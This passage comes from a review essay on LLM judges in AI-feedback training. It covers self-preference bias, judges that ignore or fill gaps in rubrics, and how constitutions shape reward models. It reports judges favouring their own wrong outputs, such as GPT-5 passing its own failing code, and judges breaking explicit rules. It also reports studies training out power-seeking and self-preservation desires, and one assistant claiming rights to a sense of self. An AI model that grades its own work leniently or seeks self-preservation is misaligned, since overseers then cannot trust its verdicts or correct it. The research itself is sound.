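GPT-5 has by far the largest ratio, 20.15, although 97% of its LiveCodeBench verdicts were correct. The ratio is so large because its denominator, the rate at which GPT-5 wrongly passed unrelated models' failures, is very small. GPT-5 wrongly passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own code failed, and it would have passed about 6 at the rate it applied to unrelated models. The other 122 errors are only about 2% of its verdicts on its own code, so they would raise its measured pass rate by about two points. They would matter more if GPT-5's verdicts were used to train GPT-5, because more than a third of its failures would earn a reward.

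A ratio near 1 can also mislead. Llama 4 Maverick passed 78% of its own failures and 58% of other models', a gap of 20 points, but its ratio is only 1.34. On IFEval, only two ratios are distinguishable from 1, partly because many judges passed almost everything. The Gemma, Llama and Qwen judges wrongly passed more than 60% of unrelated models' failures. Gemma 3 4B passed 96% of them, so its ratio could not have exceeded 1.04. GPT-5 was much stricter, but it had only 32 failures of its own, and its ratio of 1.47 depends on seven wrong verdicts.

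### Other explanations for the errors

Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 passes its own faulty code partly because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests involved code that the twelve judges graded with less than 70% accuracy on average, compared with 19% for Gemma 3 4B. They also compared GPT-5's leniency towards itself with its leniency towards one other model at a time, using only tests that both models had failed. The ratio was 5.45 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.33 against Qwen3-235B. These ratios are imprecise, resting on 209 and 247 tests, but GPT-5 clearly favoured its own code.

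Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) object more broadly, in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, that a model that gets a question wrong may also be bad at judging answers to it, whoever wrote them. They reran four earlier studies in which a judge chose between its own inferior response and a better one. As a control, they replaced the judge's response with another model's inferior response to the same question. Only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded this control. In their rerun of the 2024 experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured their own worse summaries less than they favoured other models' worse summaries.

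That average includes some large effects. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Llama-3.3-70B gave its own wrong answers 23 points more support than other models' wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues found similar overall results when they used only responses with the same wrong answer as the judge's, so the remaining preference is less likely to come from judges simply repeating their own mistakes.

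Pombal and colleagues' ratio compares how a judge treats its own responses with how it treats others', so the objection applies less to their results. But they matched failures question by question only in the tests that two models both failed.

The evidence on recognition and familiarity is mixed. Pombal and colleagues asked nine open-weight judges whether they had written each response. On LiveCodeBench, the combined ratio for judges' own responses was 1.88 when they recognised them and 0.72 when they did not. This fits the recognition explanation, but a judge that assumes good-looking code must be its own would produce the same pattern. Familiarity did not fully explain the favouritism, because the ratio was still 1.48 among the quarter of responses that each judge found most predictable.

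In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found a larger role for familiarity. Across four older open-weight model families, judges gave their own family's responses 6.7 percentage points more support than the other judges gave those same responses. Controlling for how predictable each judge found the text reduced the estimated same-family effect by 61%. This does not establish familiarity as the cause, because predictable text may also be better by the judge's standards.

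### Subjective medical criteria

No program can check whether a medical response has the right tone, so for HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five of their judges, one per family, as correct. Six judges then had ratios clearly above 1, and four clearly below. The method makes some judges look fairer than they are, because their own votes help to decide what is correct. When Pombal and colleagues removed each judge's family from the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26. Llama 4 Maverick's stayed at about 0.70, so the voting did not cause its harshness towards its own responses.

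Self-preference can also change a model's overall score. After adjusting for each judge's general leniency, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points out of 100 and GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6. Five of the twelve judges underrated themselves on this measure, although Pombal and colleagues describe a clear pattern of judges overrating themselves. Six other judges also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points, so self-preference does not explain all of its 10.9 points. GPT-5's result is stronger evidence of self-preference, since only the two Claude judges also overrated it, by no more than 2 points.

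The topic of a criterion mattered more than its form. Pombal and colleagues estimated how much each type of criterion raised the odds of a wrongly favourable verdict on a judge's own responses, beyond its effect on other models' responses. Criteria about communication multiplied the odds by 6.5, with a plausible range of about 1.1 to 38. Criteria about emergency referrals and global health each roughly doubled them. Criteria that describe a fault, where a favourable verdict means overlooking it, raised them by only 8%. A criterion's length made no clear difference.

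### Whether a rubric reduces self-preference

When a judge passes its own response despite a plain breach of the criterion, it may be following its default preferences instead. But Pombal and colleagues never changed or removed a criterion, so they could not measure how much the criterion affected the verdict. Some of the errors may also occur because the judge cannot check the criterion, particularly for code.

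The format of the verdict affects self-preference. Pombal and colleagues gave nine open-weight judges the same IFEval criteria in several formats, and self-preference was considerably stronger in pairwise choices than in pass-or-fail grading. They suggest that a judge recognises its own response more easily when it sees another beside it. Overall scores showed about as much self-preference as pass-or-fail grading. These results are a reason to use separate pass-or-fail verdicts, but most preference labels come from pairwise choices.

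*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) compared judging with and without a rubric. Eight recent models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. With the rubric, every model ranked its own answers higher than the other models ranked them, by an average of 1.22 places. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen3.8-27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a sample of 100 questions judged without the rubric, the average was 1.26 places, so the rubric made almost no difference.

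This is weaker evidence against rubrics than it seems. The judges scored each answer on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness. They then had to rank the answers by overall clinical judgement, and the prompt allowed the ranking to differ from the scores. A judge could therefore follow its instructions and still rank by its default preferences. GPT-5.6 Terra's rankings did diverge from its scores. Compared with the other judges, it ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher but scored them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. Terra may score all answers strictly, which would lower its scores without affecting its rankings.

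Ansari and colleagues also had no completed review by doctors to show which judges were right. Judges may favour different qualities in a medical answer, and each model may write answers with the qualities it favours. A judge that preferred its own answers for this reason would still be showing a default preference, but for those qualities rather than for its own authorship. Telling judges who wrote each answer reduced the effect slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15.

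Awuni and colleagues also found little difference between prompts. The same-family advantage was 6.7 points with their rubric and 6.3 with a neutral prompt.

Requiring judges to choose separately on each criterion may reduce self-preference more. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had judges choose the better response on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, and the response chosen on most criteria won. This reduced the bias of strongly biased judges by 31.5% on average. Their main experiment used a neutral prompt and pairs of responses that two other models had rated as about equal. Of the 20 judges, eight favoured their own responses, nine favoured other models' responses and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most biased against its own responses, although it favoured its own code in Pombal and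 colleagues' experiment.

#### Studies that found no self-preference

Chae and colleagues removed writing style from the comparison. Ten models each chose 20 story elements from a shared list of 200, and the same models then scored the selections on a four-part rubric without being told which model had made each one. Seven of the ten gave their own selections higher average scores. This preference disappeared after the researchers adjusted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. An analysis that kept all ten judges also found no significant self-preference. These results are consistent with the idea that self-preference comes mainly from familiar wording.

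A bias reappeared when the selections were labelled. Judges scored a selection about 0.4 points higher on the seven-point scale when the prompt called it "your own selection" than when the prompt attributed it to another language model, whether or not the label was true. Ansari and colleagues used model names as labels instead, and a judge may not connect its own name with itself.

*Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) found no clear sign that five judges favoured their own model families when scoring feedback for dental hygiene students. The study had no expert grades for comparison, and its test could have missed a small effect. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) also found no family preference when judges graded examination answers with a rubric.

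### Reasoning effort and panels of judges

More reasoning did not consistently reduce self-preference. On IFEval, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 84% accurate at its default setting and about 92% accurate at low, medium and high reasoning effort, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to about 1.6. It may have passed more of its own failures, or reasoning may have removed more of its errors about other models' responses than about its own. GPT-5's ratio stayed between 1.47 and 1.71 with no consistent trend. Roytburg and colleagues found in their controlled comparison that step-by-step reasoning reduced self-preference in some cases and increased it in others, notably for Qwen models.

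A panel of judges from different families is a more promising remedy, because the judges favour different responses and can outvote one another. Pombal and colleagues took the majority verdict of five judges. On LiveCodeBench, the ratio for GPT-5's code fell from 20.15 with GPT-5 alone to 4.18 with the panel, and the ratio for Claude Sonnet 4.5's code fell from 1.78 to 1.29. On IFEval, none of the changes was statistically significant. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so much of the remaining 4.18 is probably due to its mistakes being hard to detect.

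The choice of judges also affects the outcome. In Awuni and colleagues' study, panels with one judge from the same model family as one of the two candidates reached a different result from a family-balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

Panels are much less useful against errors that judges share. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. With *k* judges and an average correlation of *φ* between their errors, the number of effectively independent votes is

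*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*)

The average correlation between judges was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and adding more similar judges could not raise that above about 2.6. The panel was 72.0% accurate, and its best member was 71.8% accurate. On a second dataset, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 points.

Kohli did not study self-preference, which should be easier for a panel to outvote because it differs between judges. But most of Soumik's judges favoured longer or more heavily formatted answers, and a panel of such judges would keep that preference even if it removed each judge's preference for its own answers.

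## What judges do when the rubric leaves the winner open

To test whether a judge follows its rubric, a researcher normally has to know which response should win under the rubric, but sometimes the rubric doesn't determine a winner. For example, a rubric that requires answers to be complete and concise doesn't settle whether a thorough 400-word answer beats an 80-word answer that leaves something out. Two people could apply every criterion of such an *underdetermined* rubric correctly and still choose different winners. A judge that must choose has to add its own rule for combining the criteria, and that rule may come from its default preferences.

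### Two weightings, two winners

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two answers to a question about how to get to campus. Answer A suggests walking or taking the bus and compares the two. Answer B briefly recommends one option. The rubric has four pass-or-fail criteria but no weights, so the table adds two possible sets of weights.

| Criterion | A | B | Weighting 1 | Weighting 2 |
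|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions travel cost | Pass | Fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | Fail | Pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| **Result** | | | A wins, 0.70 to 0.30 | B wins, 0.70 to 0.30 |

The general test works as follows. For each criterion *k*, let *x*_k be +1 if A does better, −1 if B does better and 0 if they are equal. If the weights *w*_k add up to 1, A's lead over B is

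*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*_n*x*_n

Pan and colleagues calculate A's smallest and largest lead over B across all the weightings that the rubric permits. If both are positive, A wins under every permitted weighting, and if both are negative, B does. Otherwise, the rubric leaves the winner open. In the campus example, A's lead ranges from −0.40 to +0.40 as the weights move from one weighting in the table to the other.

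If a rubric implies only that every criterion counts, a response is certain to win only when it is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. This is the *Pareto rule*. Pan and colleagues applied it to 30,425 comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compared AI models on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. The rule gave a winner in 78% of the comparisons, and when the person also chose a winner, the two disagreed only 0.9% of the time. In the other 22%, the criteria conflicted or were all tied.

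Many automated pipelines resolve conflicts between criteria by formula. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that existing rubric-based judges typically give every criterion the same weight. Equal weighting is also a trade-off rule, even though it looks neutral, and it makes the outcome depend on how the rubric's author divided it up. The two campus answers tie under equal weights, but adding a brevity criterion that only B met would make B the winner.

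### Judges that break a stated rule

Pan and colleagues built a test called TradeoffBench from simple tasks, such as adding numbers and converting units. A program writes the responses, so the researchers know which of five criteria each one meets: a correct answer, the required supporting facts, the right format, a word limit and a required word. Of the 4,200 response pairs, 1,345 contain a conflict. The other 2,855 serve as controls, because one response wins under the Pareto rule or the two are equal.

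In the main experiment, the judges saw five unnamed entries, each stating that the criterion favoured A, B or neither. They never saw the responses, so they couldn't misread them or be swayed by their style. The prompt set out the Pareto rule in full, required the answer "underdetermined" for any conflict, and prohibited weights, priorities and majority voting.

Six models that anyone can download took the test without a reasoning mode. All six got every control right, but each picked winners in conflicts where the prompt prohibited it.

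| Judge | Forbidden winners in 1,345 conflicts | Same response picked after swapping A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 119 (9%) | 0 |
| EXAONE-4.0-32B | 140 (10%) | 102 |
| OLMo-Hybrid-7B | 237 (18%) | 62 |
| Phi-4-14B | 301 (22%) | 165 |
| Qwen3-8B | 345 (26%) | 72 |
| GLM-4-9B | 1,091 (81%) | 176 |

All 577 choices counted in the last column went to the response that won more criteria. The judges fell back on the majority rule that the prompt banned. When each response won the same number of criteria, no judge ever chose the same response before and after the swap.

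But those 577 choices are only about a quarter of the 2,233 forbidden winners in the first run. The rest depended on the order. For 766 pairs, GLM-4-9B picked whichever response came first in both runs. Mistral picked a winner only when the majority's favourite came first, so it seems to have combined counting with position bias. The stable choices are better evidence of a default, but the default is to count rather than to favour any quality of a response, since the judges could not tell which entry stood for correctness.

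Reasoning almost eliminated these errors. In another experiment, three models judged every possible pattern of five entries, with and without a reasoning mode. Without reasoning, they picked a forbidden winner in 2,075 of 9,720 judgments on conflicts, or 21%. With reasoning, they did so only twice, and they got all 3,402 controls right, so they were not answering "underdetermined" every time. Layout strongly affected the models without reasoning. Qwen3-8B broke the rule in 79% of conflicts when the entries were words, 28% when they were positive and negative numbers, and 8% when they were rows in a table. A judge committed to majority voting would not vary this much with layout, so difficulty in applying the rule probably explains much of the problem.

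### Judges with no rule to follow

Few real prompts contain an explicit rule for conflicts. Pan and colleagues showed the same six judges the actual responses and asked which was better overall, with ties allowed. The judges picked a winner in 97% to 100% of 849 conflicts. These were hard cases, in which even a rubric that ranked correctness first and completeness second would not have determined a winner.

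The judges did not apply a consistent hidden rule either. In a separate set of 895 such conflicts, the single set of weights that best fit each judge's choices left between 13% and 32% of them unexplained. Position bias probably accounts for much of this, because swapping the order of the responses changed between 22% and 65% of verdicts, beyond the changes between identical runs.

OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, a much stronger judge that reasoned before answering, followed the Pareto rule when the prompt stated it. It did not pick a winner in any of 400 judgments on TradeoffBench conflicts, even though it had to read the responses and assess the criteria itself. Pan and colleagues then removed the rule and asked for a comparison on each criterion and an overall verdict. The judge could still answer "underdetermined" and did so 220 times, but it picked a winner 176 times.

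The judge's choices also tracked how many criteria each response won. It picked a winner in 5% of conflicts where each response won one criterion, 66% where the split was two to one, and 96% where it was four to one. When the split was uneven and the judge picked a winner, it always picked the response that won more criteria.

Pan and colleagues use the term *silent value completion* for picking a winner when criteria conflict, without stating how the criteria trade off. GPT-6.1-sol did this in 119 of the 400 judgments (29.8%). It stated a reason in another 52, most often that one response met more criteria, and five judgments were unclear. The 29.8% measures disclosure, not the quality of the decisions. The prompt allowed but did not require an explanation, and 52 of the 119 outputs contained no explanatory text.

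The TradeoffBench responses are also artificial. Pan and colleagues ran a smaller test on MultiPref, a collection of ordinary model responses that people had compared on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Without a trade-off rule, GPT-6.1-sol identified 37 conflicts and picked a winner in 36. It explained the trade-off in 29 of those cases, left it unstated in six, and was ambiguous in one.

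Stating a rule doesn't help if the judge scores the criteria differently from the people who wrote them. On the MultiPref pairs where four human raters all saw the same conflict, GPT-6.1-sol picked a winner in 16 of 45 judgments under the Pareto rule. Its own assessments in those cases contained no conflict, so it had applied the rule correctly. People also score criteria differently from one another. When Pan and colleagues applied the rule to a person's own criterion scores, the result contradicted that person's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases. That rose to 780 cases when they used the average scores of three other people who had rated the same pair.

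### One constitution, several decision rules

A constitution can contain dozens of principles, which leaves much more room for conflict. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, argue that a list of principles is not by itself a decision rule. They tested this on constitutions of about 30 principles, which six models had derived from human preference labels in three datasets using Inverse Constitutional AI.

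A model used each constitution to judge pairs of responses in two ways. In one, it read the whole constitution and picked a response. In the other, it applied each principle separately and a program counted the votes. The two methods agreed on 73.4% of pairs, while random verdicts would agree on about half. The choice of method therefore mattered a good deal, even though the principles, responses and model were the same.

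Part of the disagreement could be noise. When Clifford and colleagues had a model apply the same principle to the same pair of responses again, it favoured the same response 80.5% of the time. Different models agreed with each other on 72% to 73% of these votes. That is about 8 points lower than a model's agreement with itself, which suggests that models interpret some principles differently.

The judge matched people's choices on new pairs slightly more often than the vote count (64.5% compared with 60.7%). Clifford and colleagues suggest that the judge can compensate for vague wording, add criteria that the constitution lacks, and settle conflicts between principles using its own preferences. If so, some of its accuracy comes from the judge rather than the constitution. Overfitting could also explain the gap, because the researchers chose the principles to maximize the vote count's accuracy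 on the training data, where it beat the judge by 69.5% to 66.4%.

They then improved the principles by discarding weak ones early and rewriting others using the cases they got wrong. Agreement between the two methods rose to 78.4%, and their accuracy became nearly equal (65.5% for the judge and 64.6% for the vote). The rise in agreement is uncertain because the confidence intervals overlap, but it suggests that clearer principles leave less for the judge to decide. The two methods still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs.

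### Shared perceptions and different weights

Two judges can disagree because they see different qualities in the responses, or because they weigh the same qualities differently. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these causes. They had 21 judges compare 50,013 pairs of responses from 17 public datasets. Each judge picked an overall winner and decided which response had more of each of 87 attributes, such as clarity, detail and correctness.

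Even when two judges picked different winners, they agreed on 85.9% of the attribute comparisons, not far below the 91.9% when they picked the same winner. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about home workouts because they disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 found one answer more specific, and all 18 who gave a consistent verdict on insight found the other more insightful.

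The 85.9% figure somewhat overstates how much judges agree, because it covers only comparisons in which each judge gave the same answer in both orders and leaves out two judges with severe position bias. Including those two lowers it to 83.6%. Agreement was also much lower on some of the most important attributes when judges picked different winners: 66.0% on whether the final answer was correct, 64.2% on factual accuracy and 68.4% on the quality of the strategy. *Autorubric* (2026) reports similar difficulty with pass-or-fail criteria. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash agreed on 78.5% of 2,793 verdicts about answers from AI research systems, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.53.

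#### Estimating the weights

Cao and colleagues estimated how much each attribute counted for each judge by predicting its overall verdicts from its attribute comparisons:

P(A wins) = σ(*b* + *w*₁*d*₁ + … + *w*₈₇*d*₈₇)

Here *d*_k records which response had more of attribute *k*, *w*_k is the estimated weight of that attribute, and *b* allows for a general lean towards A or B. The formula predicted about 82% of verdicts. It describes a judge's behaviour but does not show that the model performs such a calculation.

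Each judge's weights were stable, but they differed from other judges' weights. Estimates from separate halves of the data had a reliability of at least 0.91, while the average correlation between different judges' weights was 0.61. For example, Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. The correlation was still only 0.58 when the researchers used the same attribute comparisons for every judge, so differences in how judges perceive the attributes do not explain the different weights.

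These estimates come from ordinary overall verdicts, so they describe the judges' default preferences. They are also a plausible guide to what a judge will do when a rubric lists criteria without ranking them.

#### Replacing the judge's weights

Cao and colleagues next kept each judge's attribute comparisons but learned new weights from each dataset's own preference labels, then used the formula to pick the winner. Average agreement with labels not used in the fitting rose from 66.5% to 72.0%, and all 21 judges improved. The average gain was 4.0 points without one dataset, whose labels were unusually easy to predict because the preferred responses had a distinctive style.

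For each judge and dataset, they also took the six most important attributes and compared listing them in the prompt as a rubric with learning weights for them.

| Judge | No change | Rubric listing six attributes | Learned weights for the same six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.8% | 66.8% | 68.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 66.7% | 68.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 70.8% | 73.3% | 73.3% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 68.1% | 70.7% |

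The rubric helped every judge, but for three of the four it helped less than the learned weights did. It named the right attributes but let the judge decide how much each one mattered. For Qwen3.5-4B, the rubric raised accuracy but moved the judge's estimated weights slightly further from the target. The comparison favours the learned formula, which used thousands of labels to set the weights, while the rubric used them only to choose the attributes. The comparison also doesn't show whether the judges would have followed weights written into the rubric.

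### How much the criterion scores explain

If a judge combined its criterion scores by a fixed rule, those scores would predict its overall verdict almost perfectly. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested whether they do on Arena-Hard-Auto, using the five-criterion rubric from the earlier *Style Outweighs Substance*. The judges scored each criterion and then gave an overall verdict on a five-level scale.

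The criterion scores left 26% of the variation in verdicts unexplained for GPT-4o-mini and 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For QwQ-32B, an open model from the Qwen team, the unexplained share was 52% with reasoning and about 60% without. For DeepSeek-R1-32B, it was 71% with reasoning and 87% to 90% without. Feuer and colleagues conclude that many judges do not apply their rubrics faithfully.

The prompt makes this hard to conclude. It told the judges to consider how to weight the criteria for each task, including whether factuality mattered more than style. A judge that obeyed would change its weights from task to task, and those changes would appear as unexplained variation in a formula with one set of weights. The researchers also tried a formula in which criteria could interact, but it explained only 2 to 4 points more and still could not adapt to the task.

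Some of the variation came from a technical fault. When the program could not find a score in a judge's output, it recorded a tie. This affected between 8% and 40% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's scores, depending on the set-up, so little can be learned from its figures about how it weighs criteria. GPT-4o-mini had almost no such failures, so its 26% is the most trustworthy figure, though rounding to five levels could account for part of it.

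By contrast, the criterion scores explained 99.8% of the variation in the final ranking of models. A ranking averages hundreds of verdicts for each model, which hides inconsistency in how the judge reached each one. A stable ranking is therefore poor evidence that preference labels, which each record a single verdict, follow the rubric.

### A fault in the judge or in the rubric?

On one view, a judge that picks a winner when the rubric leaves it open has failed to follow the text. On this view, the judge should report that the rubric doesn't determine a winner, rather than present its own preference as if it followed from the criteria. Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, make a broader version of this argument, objecting that models settle the meaning of contested terms such as "harmful" without the public reasons or the right of appeal that people expect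 from a court. They discuss an experiment in which judge models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. Getting the judges to agree would not resolve their objection, because agreement could hide the fact that anyone had made a choice.

The opposite view is that the rubric is at fault. If it doesn't determine a winner and the prompt accepts only "A" or "B", the judge has to add something to the rubric to choose. Human labellers face the same problem. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) argues that principles inevitably conflict, and finds that two well-known preference datasets left their human annotators too much discretion. In the MultiPref data, too, the criteria sometimes left the winner open. On 23 pairs, four raters agreed about which response was better on each criterion, but the criteria conflicted. Raters still chose opposite winners on seven of these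 pairs, and on four of those seven, raters with identical criterion scores disagreed. A judge could not have matched every rater on these pairs, however carefully it read the criteria.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose one interpretation to be useful. A rubric's author may also be relying on the judge's common sense. Hardly anyone who lists "correct answer" and "includes the required word" would want a wrong answer with the word to tie with a right answer without it, yet the Pareto rule doesn't pick a winner between them. If the judge's role is to answer as the rubric's author would, it should pick the winner it expects the author to agree with.

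Results on human data suggest that a simple rule can often pass that test. Pan and colleagues limited the weight of each of the four HUMAINE criteria to between 0.20 and 0.40, which was enough to decide conflicts where one response won three criteria and lost one. The added verdicts contradicted people's overall choices in 3.9% of cases, which is four times the Pareto rule's error rate but still low. On MultiPref, where they inferred weights from up to four of each person's earlier choices, the added verdicts were wrong in 15% of cases (16 of 106).

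Whether the judge or the rubric is at fault depends on whether the prompt said what to do in a conflict. The six judges without reasoning were given a complete rule and broke it, so they were at fault. GPT-6.1-sol picked 176 winners without a rule and none with one, which suggests the rubric was at fault. Pan and colleagues also changed the output format when they added the rule, but on MultiPref they kept the format the same and supplied the criterion scores. The result was similar, with 36 winners in 45 conflicts without the rule and none in 46 with it. However, their rule always required the judge to withhold a verdict in a conflict. A judge might be less likely to follow a rule that makes an unusual trade-off, such as ranking brevity above accuracy.

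When the rubric leaves the winner open, a judge that uses its own preferences is not default-following in the strict sense, because the rubric did not call for a different verdict. This matters for some of the evidence about length, because a rubric without weights doesn't determine how far an answer's score should fall when shortening it removes content. In training, though, filling a gap in the rubric has the same effect as overriding it, since the reward model learns the judge's own weighting either way.

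A rubric's author can avoid this by setting the weights, or at least by seeing them. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) has a separate model compare the importance of pairs of criteria for each prompt, in both orders, and tells it to answer "neutral" rather than invent a preference. The weights still come from a model, but the author can inspect and correct them before any judge uses them.

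## What changes in AI feedback training when the principles change

A developer who rewrites a constitution wants the trained model to change too. This requires the judge to give different labels, the reward model to learn the difference, and the trained model to behave differently on something the developer measures. If two constitutions produce similar models, the change in text may not have affected the judge's labels, or it may have affected them but the difference was lost at a later step. If the models differ and nothing else changed, the text probably had an effect at some step.

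### The number of principles

The original Constitutional AI paper, sometimes cited as evidence that the number of principles hardly matters, tested this at a stage of training before labelling. Bai and colleagues had a model answer a harmful prompt, criticise its answer using a randomly drawn principle, and rewrite it. They then trained a model on the rewritten answers. Using more principles did not noticeably raise the answers' harmlessness scores. They expected more principles to produce more varied answers, but did not measure this.

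Some trained models were too harsh or added stock reassurance to their answers, so the researchers rewrote the principles used in the labelling stage to discourage overreaction. Behaviour seemed to improve, but they report this only as an impression.

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) later used preference labels to test the effect of the number of principles. They trained one version of a small Llama 3 model with 58 Anthropic principles and another with 15 of them, using the same 11,230 conversations.

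| Test | Starting model | 58 principles | 15 principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting attempts to bypass safety training | 0.447 | 0.580 | 0.679 |
| Resisting misuse | 0.493 | 0.700 | 0.688 |
| Exaggerated caution (lower is better) | 0.560 | 0.420 | 0.390 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.658 | 0.660 | 0.663 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.460 | 0.492 | 0.484 |

The two trained models scored almost the same in every row except the first. This is unsurprising, because the researchers chose the 15 principles to represent the full list with less repetition. They did only one training run per constitution, so the 10-point gap in the first row could come from the principles or from chance.

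Kyrychenko and colleagues also checked how well the two trained models followed each of the 58 principles. For each principle, a Llama-3-8B judge compared their answers to 300 questions with the starting model's. On average, the trained models won 45.5% and 45.9% of these comparisons, so by this measure training on the constitution did not improve compliance overall. Both models did well on avoiding aggression (about 63%) and badly on showing ethical awareness without sounding condescending (23% and 21%).

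#### Labels under matching and mismatched principles

The same study includes a small test of the judge itself, Llama-3-8B. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote 50 questions to test ten principles, and each question had one response that fitted the principle and one that didn't. The judge picked the fitting response 90.0% of the time when it was given the matching principle, and 77.1% of the time when it was given one of the other nine instead.

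The researchers attribute the 77.1% to many principles also applying to questions written for other principles. A default preference for the better-written or more sensible response would have the same effect, and the test cannot distinguish the two explanations. Either way, most of the 90% did not depend on having the right principle in the prompt. The matching principle closed 56% of the gap between 77.1% and a perfect score.

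A larger experiment suggests that the principles did affect this judge's choices. It chose between responses in 1,800 conversations under each of 185 principles, and its choices matched people's between 51.1% and 62.5% of the time, depending on the principle. A judge that ignored the principles would have matched people about equally often under all of them, and sampling error is too small to explain the whole range. But the principles with the lowest agreement, such as those against giving medical or financial advice, don't apply to most conversations, so the judge may have been guessing when it was given them.

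### One general principle or many specific ones

Kundu and colleagues ran a cleaner comparison in 2023, in which only the principles differed. They wanted to discourage five traits in a model's statements: desire for power, desire for self-preservation, desire for self-replication, a taste for risk, and insistence on its own identity. One constitution had four principles for each trait, and the other had nine that all expressed one general idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The judge labelled the same pairs of responses under each constitution, and the researchers trained a reward model on each set of labels.

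Kundu and colleagues tested the reward models on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items, in which one answer expressed an unwanted trait and another did not. The reward model trained with the specific constitution did somewhat better on average. The one trained with the general constitution came close on some traits, but on self-identity it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. They suggest this is because an AI's sense of identity has less to do with what is good for humanity.

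The general constitution gave the better reward model on 500 comparisons about ordinary harmfulness, reversing the order. Each constitution therefore did better on the material closer to its text. This would be expected if the judge followed the principles at least in part, and is hard to explain if it gave the same labels under both.

The general constitution worked well on the traits only when the reward model had 175 billion parameters. The judge was the same 175-billion-parameter model throughout, but the smaller reward models failed to learn the distinction from its labels. The result is therefore not evidence that smaller judges cannot apply a broad principle.

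A judge's success with a general principle is also weak evidence that it follows the principle's text. A principle about the good of humanity leaves almost everything to the judge's own idea of good, which Kundu and colleagues call a potentially huge problem. A judge whose defaults already suit the developer will produce good labels under such a principle. Kundu and colleagues compared their models with ones trained on human labels or other constitutions, so their results do not show how well the judge would have done without any principle.

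Kundu and colleagues also trained complete assistants. Crowdworkers found the assistant trained on the general constitution, plus human labels for helpfulness, nearly as harmless as one trained on the original Constitutional AI principles. It also expressed much less desire for power or survival. When asked whether it had a right to self-identity, it said no, while the other assistant claimed "some basic rights to define a sense of self". However, the two reward models were trained on different questions as well as different principles, so this comparison cannot isolate the effect of the principles.

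The benefit of a detailed constitution may depend on the skill it is meant to improve. *Evaluating the role of 'Constitutions' for learning from AI feedback* (Redgate, Bean and Mahdi, 2024) used four constitutions to improve communication with patients in medical interviews, and had 215 people compare the results. Detailed constitutions helped with emotive qualities, but none of the four beat the baseline on practical skills such as gathering and providing information.

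### More detailed labelling instructions

Developers can also keep the goal fixed and explain it in more detail. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, using Google's PaLM 2 to judge 3,000 to 4,000 pairs of responses for each of three tasks. The short prompt essentially asked which response was better, and the detailed one resembled the instructions that human raters usually get. The table shows how often the judge agreed with people's labels.

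| Task | Short prompt | Detailed prompt | Short prompt and two worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | 76.1% | 77.4% | 75.7% |
| Helpfulness | 67.8% | 67.6% | 66.8% |
| Harmlessness | 69.4% | 70.1% | 72.1% |

The detailed instructions changed agreement by at most 1.3 points, far less than changing the judge did. On summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model reached 78.0% agreement with its best prompt, while the smallest reached 62.7%.

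Lee, Phatale and colleagues suggest that judging helpfulness and harmlessness is easier to understand than judging summaries, so explaining the task in more detail helps less. Murugadoss and colleagues also found that detailed rubrics often added little. Neither study changed what the judge was asked to reward, so the small gain does not show that the judge would ignore different instructions.

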